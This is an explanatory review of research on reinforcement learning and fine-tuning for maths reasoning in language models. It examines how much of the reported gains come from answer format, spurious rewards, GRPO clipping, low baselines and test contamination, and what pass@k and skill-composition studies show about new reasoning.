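In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own solutions and a program checks the final answers against a key. The usual algorithm is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model writes several solutions to the same problem, and each gets a reward *r* of 1 if its answer matches the key and 0 if not. Training then makes the rewarded solutions more probable and the others less so, in proportion to

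$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

The program has to find the answer before it can check it. Most set-ups look for a LaTeX command that draws a box around the final answer, and a correct answer without the box gets no reward. Suppose a model writes eight solutions, of which two are correct and boxed, two are correct but unboxed, and four are wrong. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so *A* is +1.73 for the first two and −0.58 for the other six. Training therefore discourages the correct unboxed solutions as much as the wrong ones. A model that often omits the box can raise its reward and its test score by learning to include it, without getting any better at maths.

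*Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation* tested Qwen3 models on MATH-500 with a program that looked for each final answer after the word "Answer:". The scores were 20 to more than 40 points below the published ones. The evaluators suspected that the models were putting their answers in `\boxed{}` by default, which the program did not check.

### Rewarding only the format

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, trained models with no answer key at all. Their method, RENT, rewards a model for being sure of the tokens it writes. It measures this by the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token,

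$$H = -\sum p \ln p,$$

which is low when one token has nearly all the probability. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69, while a 99% favourite and a 1% alternative give 0.06.

As a control, Prabhudesai and colleagues also trained models with a reward for format only. For six models, they compared scores before training, after format-only training and after training with the full method. Format explained part of the gain, but they conclude that it did not explain all of it. The rest need not be new reasoning. A reward for confidence contains no information about which answers are right, so it can hardly teach a model any maths. It probably makes the model settle more often on answers it already favoured.

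Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tried a wider range of rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model pretrained for maths. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Reward | A solution earns 1 if | After 150 steps | After 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | its answer matches the key | 78.2% | 78.5% |
| Majority | its answer matches the untrained model's most common one | 76.4% | 76.5% |
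| Incorrect | its answer matches that common one, on problems where it is wrong | 73.6% | 73.5% |
| Format | it contains a box with something in it | 71.4% | 63.2% |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 65.0% | 70.8% |

The share of the gain due to format depends on when training stops. After 150 steps, rewarding format had raised the score by 22.0 points and rewarding correct answers had raised it by 28.8, so format alone produced 76% of the gain. After 300 steps, it produced 47%. A single run is therefore not enough to determine whether format accounts for more than half of the gain.

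The format reward did more than teach this model to put its answers in a box. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. After 150 steps of the format reward, 93% of solutions contained code. If the accuracy of each kind of solution had stayed the same, that shift would have brought the score to only about 59%, so something else must have improved as well. Shao and colleagues mention that the trained models also repeated themselves less.

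The gain vanished when training rewarded only boxed answers without Python. But this reward also pushed the model away from Python, its better method, and that loss could have cancelled out a gain from boxing.

### Why random rewards can raise a score

A random reward depends on neither the format nor the correctness of a solution. Even if most of the model's solutions are correct, that alone cannot make the reward work. GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, so most of the penalized solutions would be correct too, just like most of the rewarded ones.

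The 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* proposes that the cause is clipping, a detail of GRPO. GRPO makes several updates from the same batch of solutions, and once a token's probability has moved a set percentage from its old value, clipping stops the updates from encouraging it to move further. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, work through an example with a limit of 20%. For a token that starts at a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6. Under random rewards, the average push is zero between the limits, upward below the lower one and downward above the upper one, so the probability tends to stay where it is. For a token that starts at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. The only systematic push is then upward, which makes whatever the model already tended to write more common.

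Clipping in GRPO can favour behaviour that was already likely, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B included writing code. Under random rewards, the share of its solutions containing code rose to 95.6%. Shao and colleagues switched clipping off in three ways, and code use and accuracy no longer rose in the runs they compared. With other random seeds, unclipped runs sometimes improved and sometimes got worse. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same bias in a much simpler choice between two options that are equally good on average. GRPO came to favour whichever option had been more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, an older algorithm, did not.

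If this explanation is right, random rewards should help only models whose habits are good. Shao and colleagues found that random and incorrect rewards either did little for Llama and OLMo 2 models or made them worse. An instruction-tuned OLMo 2 7B used code in 98% of its solutions, and 21.0% of those were correct, compared with 40.0% of its plain-language solutions. The format and incorrect rewards both lowered its score, but they raised it by 8.9 and 5.5 points, respectively, when they also excluded Python.

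The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B was also worse with code, and 94% of its gain came from problems on which it switched from code to language. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 58% of the gain came from problems on which it switched from language to code. Both models gained mainly by making more use of a method they already had.

Writing code does not explain all of these gains, though. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), spurious rewards improved an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on two kinds of task, even though that model almost never wrote code before or after training. A model may have many other habits that training can strengthen.

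### Starting scores that were too low

The size of a gain also depends on the starting score. A 2025 critique by Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning, including *Spurious Rewards*. Most reported a score before training that was well below the same model's official score or its score in a standardized evaluation. In quite a few, even the trained model scored lower than the untrained model had in those other evaluations. Chandak and colleagues argue that better prompts, recommended sampling settings and more careful answer extraction could have produced the same improvement without training.

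Published MATH-500 scores for the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B differ by as much as 14.2 points. Shao and colleagues measured 49.4%, but Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, list 63.6%. From the higher baseline, the correct reward would have added 14.9 points instead of 29.1, the random reward 7.2 instead of 21.4, and the format reward nothing.

This calculation may understate the gain from training, because it compares scores from two set-ups and a better prompt might also have raised the trained models' scores. Chandak and colleagues also compared published figures and did not retest the trained models. They concede that some of the official scores came from prompts with solved examples, while some of the trained models were given none.

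However, Shao and colleagues' own tests support the critique. Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin every solution with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. Their follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that a prompt irrelevant to the problems raised the score by 19.4 points without changing the model's weights, nearly as much as 300 steps of training with random rewards. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat layout sharply lowered the scores of Qwen base models, which had never been trained to use it. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the score it could reach without the layout.

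If a model can do the maths but loses 15 points to an unfamiliar prompt, training that recovers those points has taught it to cope with the prompt rather than to reason better. The understated starting score is therefore evidence for the format argument, and not only an error to remove.

### Worked solutions with errors in them

In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates solutions written by someone else, so a researcher can damage one feature of the solutions and measure how much of the gain disappears. Two groups did this in 2025.

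Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on ten solutions written by its instruction-tuned version, going through them 20 times. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned the larger Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, a model that checks its work and backtracks before answering. The table gives average scores over five maths tests for Yang and colleagues and four for Li and colleagues, so the two columns are not directly comparable.

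| Training solutions | Yang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.8% | 56.7% |
| Undamaged | 64.0% | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 62.6% | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | – | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | – | 2.7% |
| Garbled characters | 51.6% | – |
| Working that does not match the answer | 46.7% | – |
| All steps shuffled | 52.4% | 56.1% |
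| All steps deleted from the thinking | – | 49.5% |
| Final answers only | 8.3% | – |

Training on ten solutions raised the smaller model's average score by 26 points, and 94% of that gain remained when all ten answers were wrong. Ten examples cannot teach much maths, and five different random sets of ten gave similar results. Yang and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from "format alignment".

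They use "format", though, to mean the whole step-by-step solution, which is much broader than the form of the final answer. The difference matters because the ten answer-only examples also showed the model how to present a final answer, yet they cut its average to 8.3%, far below where it started. The model had presumably learned to answer at once, as the Qwen model fine-tuned on commonsense questions did when it gave the wrong number of asymptotes. Examples that showed the working helped even when their final answers were wrong.

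The starting score is uncertain here as well. On CollegeMath, one of the five tests, the untrained model scored 21.6% according to one table and 37.5% according to another. Training on the undamaged solutions brought the score to 47.9%, so the gain was either 26 points or 10. Solved examples in the prompt also didn't have the effect that Chandak and colleagues would predict. With two examples, the untrained model's score on GSM8K fell from 57.7% to 28.1%, although its score on olympiad problems rose from 16.6% to 29.8%. Such a large drop on easy problems suggests that something was wrong with the prompt.

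Li and colleagues also found that content mattered little, but their description of its effect as "minimal" is too strong. Training on the undamaged solutions raised the average score by 9.6 points. Wrong answers reduced that gain by 3.2 points, or a third, and replacing 70% of the digits reduced it by 4.3, or nearly half. Most of the 3.2-point drop could be luck, though, because it comes largely from AIME 2024, a set of 30 American competition problems, of which the model solved nine instead of twelve.

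The loss from shuffling is easier to trust. Shuffling lowered the score on the 500 problems of MATH-500 from 89.2% to 81.8%, below the model's 84.8% before training.

### Is the order of the steps part of the format?

A grading program reads only the final answer, so no benchmark requires the steps before it to be in a particular order. A shuffled solution also has the same words, layout and length as the original. If the model had learned only what a solution looks like, shuffling should have done little harm. The logic depends on the order, because each step uses the results of earlier ones and backtracking makes sense only after a dead end.

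Another of Li and colleagues' results supports this. When they deleted two thirds of the steps from the training solutions, the trained model still used phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively" 45 times as often as before training and wrote nine times as much, but its average score fell from 56.7% to 53.5%. When they instead removed every sentence with such a phrase from the training data, the score was still 63.0%. Sounding like careful reasoning was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for the gain.

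Damaged training data can itself make a model worse, so these results don't show that the undamaged solutions taught the model to reason in an order it couldn't have managed before. A model trained on shuffled steps learns to write steps that don't follow from each other, just as the model trained on random digits learned to write random digits and scored 2.7%. Training on solutions with all the steps deleted left the model 7 points worse than no training, so at least some of the loss came from harm done by the damaged data, not just from the lack of useful steps.

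The order of steps is therefore best counted as reasoning, not answer format, but learning it could still be elicitation. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could already do algebra, check a result and try a second approach. A few thousand examples may have taught it when to do each.

The two groups also got different results from shuffling, probably because their models had different things left to learn. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the shuffled solutions kept more than half of the gain. A base model that starts at an average of 37.8% can gain a lot just from writing out its working and putting its final answer in a box. An instruction-tuned model that already scores 84.8% on MATH-500 must be doing both, so what it has left to improve is mainly how it organizes long solutions.

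### Twenty-six bytes and 29 solutions

Another way to limit what training can teach is to limit how much of the model it can change. LoRA normally adds at least a few million trainable numbers to a model of 8 billion parameters. Morris and colleagues developed a version, TinyLoRA, that can go down to one. It changes a weight matrix *W* to

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + U\Sigma\,(v_1P_1 + \dots + v_uP_u)\,V^{\top}.$$

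The original weights determine *U*, *Σ* and *V*, and the matrices *P* are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the numbers *v*. All the layers can share the same few numbers. With 13 of them, stored in two bytes each, the update takes 26 bytes.

After reinforcement learning with this update, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored about 91% on GSM8K. The update's 26 bytes are about enough to store a short phrase, so the training cannot have added many mathematical facts or memorised solutions. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions.

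The size of the gain is unclear because the reported scores before training differ. The text of the paper gives 76%, which would make the gain 15 points. The paper's results table gives 88.2% for this model and 76.0% for the smaller 3B one, so the text may have the wrong model's score, or the two figures may come from different prompts. Prabhudesai and colleagues report 90.6% for the untrained 7B model, which would leave almost no gain.

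The harder tests are better evidence. Over six benchmarks, the 7B model averaged 40.3% before training, 50.1% with 13 trained numbers (26 bytes) and 55.2% after reinforcement learning on all 7.6 billion parameters. Training 13 numbers therefore produced two thirds of the full gain, and training 196 produced 87% of it. These starting scores may also be too low, but if so, most of the full gain also came from prompts and format.

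Supervised fine-tuning reached 83% on GSM8K with 13 trained numbers and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues estimate that it needs updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to match reinforcement learning. They argue that a model imitating a written solution has to absorb all of its wording, relevant or not, while a reward reinforces only what made the difference between success and failure. A large supervised update therefore doesn't show that the model had a lot of maths to learn.

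*Tina* (Wang, Asilis and colleagues, 2026) similarly suggests that cheap LoRA training succeeds on a 1.5-billion-parameter model because it quickly adapts the model to the form of reasoning that earns rewards, while leaving its knowledge largely unchanged. Both explanations are hypotheses about elicitation in general, which includes changes of style that make a model work through a problem at greater length, as well as changes that only make it put its answer in a box.

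Small amounts of training data give similar results, but only in large models. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, training on just 29 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 brought out substantial reasoning ability in the 32B version of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The 1.5B and 7B versions gained little or got worse, even though they became better at predicting solutions of this kind. Since learning the form of the solutions did not help the smaller models solve problems, the 32B model probably already had the skills that long solutions depend on.

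Yang and colleagues' 7B model gained a great deal from only ten solutions. But it was a base model pretrained for maths, and its own instruction-tuned version wrote the solutions, so they were close to what the base model might have written itself. Yang and colleagues found that this similarity mattered more than the strength of the model that wrote the solutions.

### Had Qwen seen the test questions?

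If MATH-500 was in Qwen's pretraining data, training may have produced these gains by bringing out memorised answers. To check this, Wu and colleagues gave models the beginning of each problem and let them continue. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the rest of the question, about perfect powers of 2, word for word and then solved it.

The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a problem exactly from its first 60%.

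| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two tests in the bottom rows came out after Qwen2.5, and neither Qwen model could complete any of their problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. These results are hard to explain unless many of the test questions were in Qwen's training data, often with their solutions.

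The harder question is whether memorised answers caused the gains. To find out, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems, each a long expression with five or ten steps, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them by reinforcement learning. Because the answers are long decimals, which a model rarely gets exactly right, they gave partial credit. For a model's answer *a* and a correct answer *b*, the reward was

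$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right),$$

where *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With correct rewards the model improved steadily. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems, which Wu and colleagues put down to learning the format, and these faded on ten-step ones. Rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination was the main reason random rewards had worked on MATH-500.

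The experiment does not fully support that conclusion, because the new problems differ from MATH-500 in more than being new. On ten-step arithmetic, the model typically gave its tokens a probability of around 0.5, and Wu and colleagues say clipping has no effect at that level. The model was much more confident on MATH-500. Random rewards should strengthen any answer that a model is confident about, whether it memorised the answer or can work it out easily. A fairer comparison would use new problems in the style of MATH-500 that the model can already solve with some confidence.

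Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when Shao and colleagues changed the numbers in familiar problems, which recall of stored answers cannot explain. But when they retold the same problems as different stories, the model stopped using code, so its method may be tied to wording it had seen. On AIME 2025, which it cannot have memorised, training with rewards other than the correct one changed its score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, compared with gains of about 10 points on AIME 2024. This difference fits contamination, but each test has only 30 problems.

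Later work has not settled the matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training data did not overlap with Qwen's, but this does not rule out contamination of the test questions. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) locates layers of the network that seem to switch the model into recalling answers. But its tests count a question as leaked whenever the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes much of what they are meant to show. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, still lists clipping, contamination and the general strength of the model as competing explanations.

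All three explanations imply that the model had what it needed for these gains before the training began, so the gains from random rewards are poor evidence of new reasoning. They are also poor evidence for the format argument, because if half of MATH-500 was in the pretraining data, some of the points that seem to come from format may come from memorised answers that the model only had to put in a box. Those points would not appear on a test the model had never seen.

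Training with correct rewards had a larger effect on the new arithmetic problems. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average reward above what the model had earned before training when only the best of 16 attempts was counted. An instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B never passed its own best-of-16 average. Because answers could earn partial credit, some of Qwen's gain could have come from closer approximations. The untrained Qwen might also have matched the trained one if given more than 16 attempts. But neither memorised answers nor learning to put answers in a box can explain the gain.

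## Evidence that post-training can add reasoning the base model lacked

Format-only rewards and training just 13 parameters each produced large gains in maths, which suggests that the models already had most of the ability they needed. To show that post-training added new reasoning, researchers need evidence that the base model could not have solved the same problems with more attempts. They usually test this by sampling hundreds of answers to each problem.

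### Counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Researchers don't know *p*, so they sample *n* answers, where *n* is at least *k*, count the *c* correct ones and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

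The fraction is the share of possible groups of *k* answers that contain no correct one. If one of four answers is correct, three of the six possible pairs contain it, so pass@2 is 50%. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

Training can move pass@1 and pass@256 in opposite directions, as in this invented benchmark of two problems.

| | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
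|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After training | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

When each question is asked once, the trained model gives five times as many correct answers as the untrained one. But it can no longer solve problem B, which the untrained model would almost always solve within 256 attempts. If the success rate on problem B had stayed at 2%, pass@1 would have risen to 31% and pass@256 would hardly have changed.

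### Base models that catch up with their trained versions

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, programming and visual maths problems. The maths models included Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained versions scored higher with one attempt per problem (pass@1), but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, a 32B base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version with 128 attempts (pass@128).

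Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems. They tested it on those problems, on 821 new ones from the same collection and on MATH-500.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
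| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

On the new problems, most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps and most of the loss in pass@256 came later. The later training mainly improved results on the 2,000 training problems, so the model may have been memorising answers by then.

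In a separate comparison on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and that the base model sets the limit on its reasoning. Their results support the first claim well, but the second is about what reinforcement learning can do in general, and the experiments cover only several particular training runs.

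Their method also removes much of the penalty for bad formatting. The base models often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical answers, but over hundreds of attempts, some of their correct answers were also in the right format. If post-training only taught the answer format, or otherwise only drew out reasoning the base models already had, the base models should catch up under these conditions.

### A theoretical limit on reinforcement learning

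Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, give a mathematical reason to expect such a limit. They assume that training rewards correct answers and penalizes the model for moving away from the base model. Let *Q* be the base model's probability of answering a question correctly and *β* the strength of the penalty. The best model under this objective answers correctly with probability

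$$\frac{Qa}{(1-Q) + Qa}, \qquad a = e^{1/\beta},$$

which means that training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by *a*. If *a* is 100, a success rate of 10% rises to 92%, but a rate of one in a million rises only to about one in ten thousand. A rate of zero stays at zero.

Adding new reasoning with GRPO is also hard in practice, because a model learns nothing from a problem if every solution in the group is wrong. This is most likely to happen on the problems that most require new reasoning.

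The theorem sets a fixed limit on *a* only when training includes the penalty, which Yue and colleagues left out when they trained their own models. The theorem also treats each question separately, whereas a real model uses the same weights for all of them. Practice on easier problems can therefore help a model solve harder ones that it would never have solved during training.

### Longer training and help from a teacher

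*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), one reply to Yue and colleagues, trained for longer on more varied tasks. It ran more than 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using maths, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the starting model failed however many attempts it had. Longer training alone can't explain this, because pass@256 fell steadily as Yue and colleagues trained for longer. Yue and colleagues used 2,000 problems, all maths, which left less to learn once the model had improved on them. But the *ProRL* model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, so the result does not show what reinforcement learning would add to a model straight from pretraining.

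Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to address the problem of groups with no correct solution. They had a model attempt each training problem 256 times, then chose ten problems that it solved only after many attempts and ten that it never solved. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to those 20 problems, then ran ordinary GRPO. They repeated the whole process three times.

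Across five models, average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500 rose by 9.8 points with the teacher's help and fell by 0.5 with GRPO alone. The effect of GRPO alone varied widely between models, raising Qwen3-8B by 14 points and lowering Llama 3.1 8B by 15. Qwen3-8B gained 17 points with the teacher's help, so it could have made most of that gain without a teacher. The AIME tests are so small, though, that solving one more problem raises a model's average over the three tests by about a point.

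Cai and colleagues also counted 538 cases in which a model failed to solve a test problem in 256 attempts before training. After training, the models solved 226 of these but failed in 38 cases where they had succeeded before. Luck explains part of this, since a model with a 1-in-256 chance of success per attempt solves a problem in only 63% of sets of 256 attempts. But luck alone would produce about as many losses as gains, so most of the change must be real.

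Some of the improvement could still come from a change of format. Before the training, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model built for long reasoning, solved 0% of AIME 2024 problems in one attempt and 16.7% in 256 attempts. The older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 3.3% and 46.7%. The reasoning model probably scored so badly because it reached the output limit or gave answers that the grading program couldn't read. If so, format problems lowered its score even with 256 attempts, and it may already have been able to solve some of the problems counted as newly solved.

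### Combining functions the model already knows

The clearest evidence for new reasoning comes from Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of characters and gave them meaningless names, so no model could know from pretraining what each one did. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring letters and turns "tihess" into "tihes".

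They started with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained it in two stages.

1. The model solved problems with one function while it could see the function's definition. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 116,000 of its correct solutions with the definitions removed, so it had to remember what each function does.
2. Copies of this model then practised with the definitions hidden. Some practised single functions, and others practised pairs, such as applying func_16 and then repeating the result three times. Reinforcement learning rewarded only a correct final string.

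The second stage used only some of the functions, and the test problems combined the others, with 256 problems for each number of functions combined. For comparison, Yuan and colleagues trained a copy by rejection fine-tuning, in which a model imitates its own correct solutions.

| Second stage | Two functions | Three functions | Four functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, single functions | under 25% | near 0% | near 0% |
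| Rejection fine-tuning, pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% | – |
| Reinforcement learning, pairs | 64% | 27% | about 15% |

Format cannot explain this result, because the copy trained on single functions solved about 90% of single-function problems in the same answer format but failed almost every three-function problem. Memorised answers cannot explain it either, because the second stage never included the functions used in the test.

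The advantage also grew with more attempts. On problems with five functions, a copy trained on both single functions and pairs led the starting model by 4 points at pass@1 and about 25 at pass@1024. If reinforcement learning had only made existing solutions more frequent, the lead should have shrunk, as it did on problems with one or two functions. Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such gains because they used problems that base models could already solve. Their explanation fits the MATH-500 results, where Qwen2.5-7B solved 96% of the problems within 256 attempts. It fits the new competition problems less well, because the base model failed to solve 31% of them, yet training still lowered pass@256.

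It is harder to say how new the ability was. Llama had presumably seen many nested functions in computer code during pretraining. In more than half of its failures on three-function problems, the starting model ignored the composition, for instance by working through only one function. This error disappeared after reinforcement learning on pairs. The first stage had trained the model only on single functions, so it may have taught Llama to stop after one, and reinforcement learning may have reversed this. The failure of rejection fine-tuning counts against this explanation, since training on thousands of complete solutions should have been enough to correct the error. Testing the original Llama on compositions with the definitions in the prompt would help show whether the ability was new.

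The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned basic Countdown skills solved 17% of puzzles with three numbers. After reinforcement learning on string functions, including pairs of them, but on no Countdown puzzles, it solved 35%. A model with the same string training but no basic Countdown skills failed completely.

### What composition seems to require

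Other experiments also suggest that a model has to practise combining skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that learned two maths skills separately through reinforcement learning usually could not combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on individual skills may not be enough for tasks that combine them, and that training on the combined tasks also improves the individual skills.

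Models also need to learn individual skills before they learn to combine them. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), Llama 3.2 1B scored 10.5% on a test of unfamiliar skill combinations after fine-tuning directly on combined problems. It scored 36.9% when it first learned the individual skills and then practised combining them through reinforcement learning.

*Composition-RL* (2026) joins pairs of existing problems so that a model needs the answer to one to solve the other. Adding these pairs to reinforcement learning raised an 8B model's accuracy on chains of three problems from 46.4% to 73.7%, and models of three other sizes also improved. Practice on short chains therefore helped with longer ones. But the scores are average accuracy over eight attempts, so the models trained without pairs might have solved the same chains with more tries.

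*Select and Improve* (2026) found a stricter condition. Its models did chains of calculations in an unusual number system. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts helped only if earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two, even though the models could already do each part. The paper notes that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result. The results may differ because the practice problems were not equally hard. Llama practised on pairs, some of which it could already solve, while a model that starts with chains of three to five may never produce a correct solution to learn from.

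Ni and colleagues also found that, in small models they trained from scratch, reinforcement learning improved performance on unfamiliar tasks only when pretraining had included enough similar data.

The new combinations have so far been fairly close to what the models practised. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models wrote programs that simulate moving objects. After reinforcement learning, they fully solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined features in new ways, compared with almost none before. Their success rate stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* that models trained on Countdown could handle more numbers than in training and build expressions with structures absent from training, but some structures remained difficult.

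*Primitives and Paths* (2026) reviews much of this work and concludes that making existing solutions more frequent cannot explain every gain from reinforcement learning. That seems right, but the evidence is mainly for new combinations of skills the models already had. It gives little reason to think that reinforcement learning often creates individual skills from nothing.

### Elicitation, creation and what a model can reach

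*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, May 2026) proposes a way to describe both kinds of result. It defines a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours the model can practically produce within a limited budget for sampling, search and training. Elicitation makes behaviours in this set more frequent, while creation adds behaviours to it. The paper distinguishes four situations.

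- The model already behaves in the desired way fairly often, and training makes it reliable. Learning an answer format usually belongs here.
- The behaviour is rare but appears if someone samples enough answers. Training can make it common and raise a score dramatically, but this is still elicitation.
- The behaviour depends on a series of unlikely steps, so ordinary sampling hardly ever completes it. Reaching it may take search, rewards for intermediate steps, or tools.
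- The model has no chance of producing the behaviour without new information or a different kind of training.

The paper has no experiments and doesn't offer a single way to measure accessible support. It is mainly useful for separating the effect of training from the name of the method. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can each involve imitation or discovery, though researchers often describe the first as imitation and the second as discovery.

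| | Mostly elicitation | Extends what the model can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | ten worked solutions, most of whose benefit survived wrong final answers | long solutions from a stronger model |
| Reinforcement learning | most of the maths runs that Yue and colleagues tested | practice on pairs of string functions |

The top-right entry comes from Yue and colleagues, who compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version fine-tuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1. The fine-tuned version was clearly ahead of the base model at every number of attempts, unlike the version trained by reinforcement learning. Imitation can therefore give a model reasoning it could not reach before, if the imitated solutions contain that reasoning. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* also traces a new ability to supervised training. Its base models could not write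 any correct programs in an unfamiliar language with 119 basic operations, but they learned to combine the operations during fine-tuning.

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model produces during training. It does more than elicit existing abilities when practice on problems the model can sometimes solve improves its performance on problems it previously could not solve.

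### Lucky guesses and very rare successes

Pass@k counts a correct answer even if the reasoning behind it is wrong. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues removed 12 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems because the base model occasionally got them right without showing any working. The pattern on the other 18 was similar to the pattern on the full set.

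They also read the correct answers to the hardest remaining problems, those a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of six AIME problems, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. On GSM8K, the base model had one for 24 of 25 problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. Lucky guesses are therefore unlikely to explain most of the base models' successes, though the AIME sample is tiny. The programming results support the same conclusion, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

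On multiple-choice questions, random guessing produces a high pass@k even when k is small. It gives a pass@8 of 99.6% on two-option questions and a pass@20 of nearly 99% on CommonsenseQA, which has five options. Pass@k on WinoGrande or PIQA, which have two options, therefore gives almost no evidence of what a model can work out.

The other objection is that pass@k can credit a model with an ability it shows too rarely to be useful. A model that solves a problem once in a million attempts has about a 0.03% chance of solving it within 256 attempts, but a 95% chance within three million. Language models give almost every possible text some probability, so with enough attempts any model would solve everything. Yue and colleagues accept this but reply that their base models succeeded within 128 to 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number. But someone without an answer key still has to find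 the correct answer among hundreds of wrong ones. For that person, a rise in pass@1 from 1% to 60% is a large improvement, even if the model has learned nothing new.

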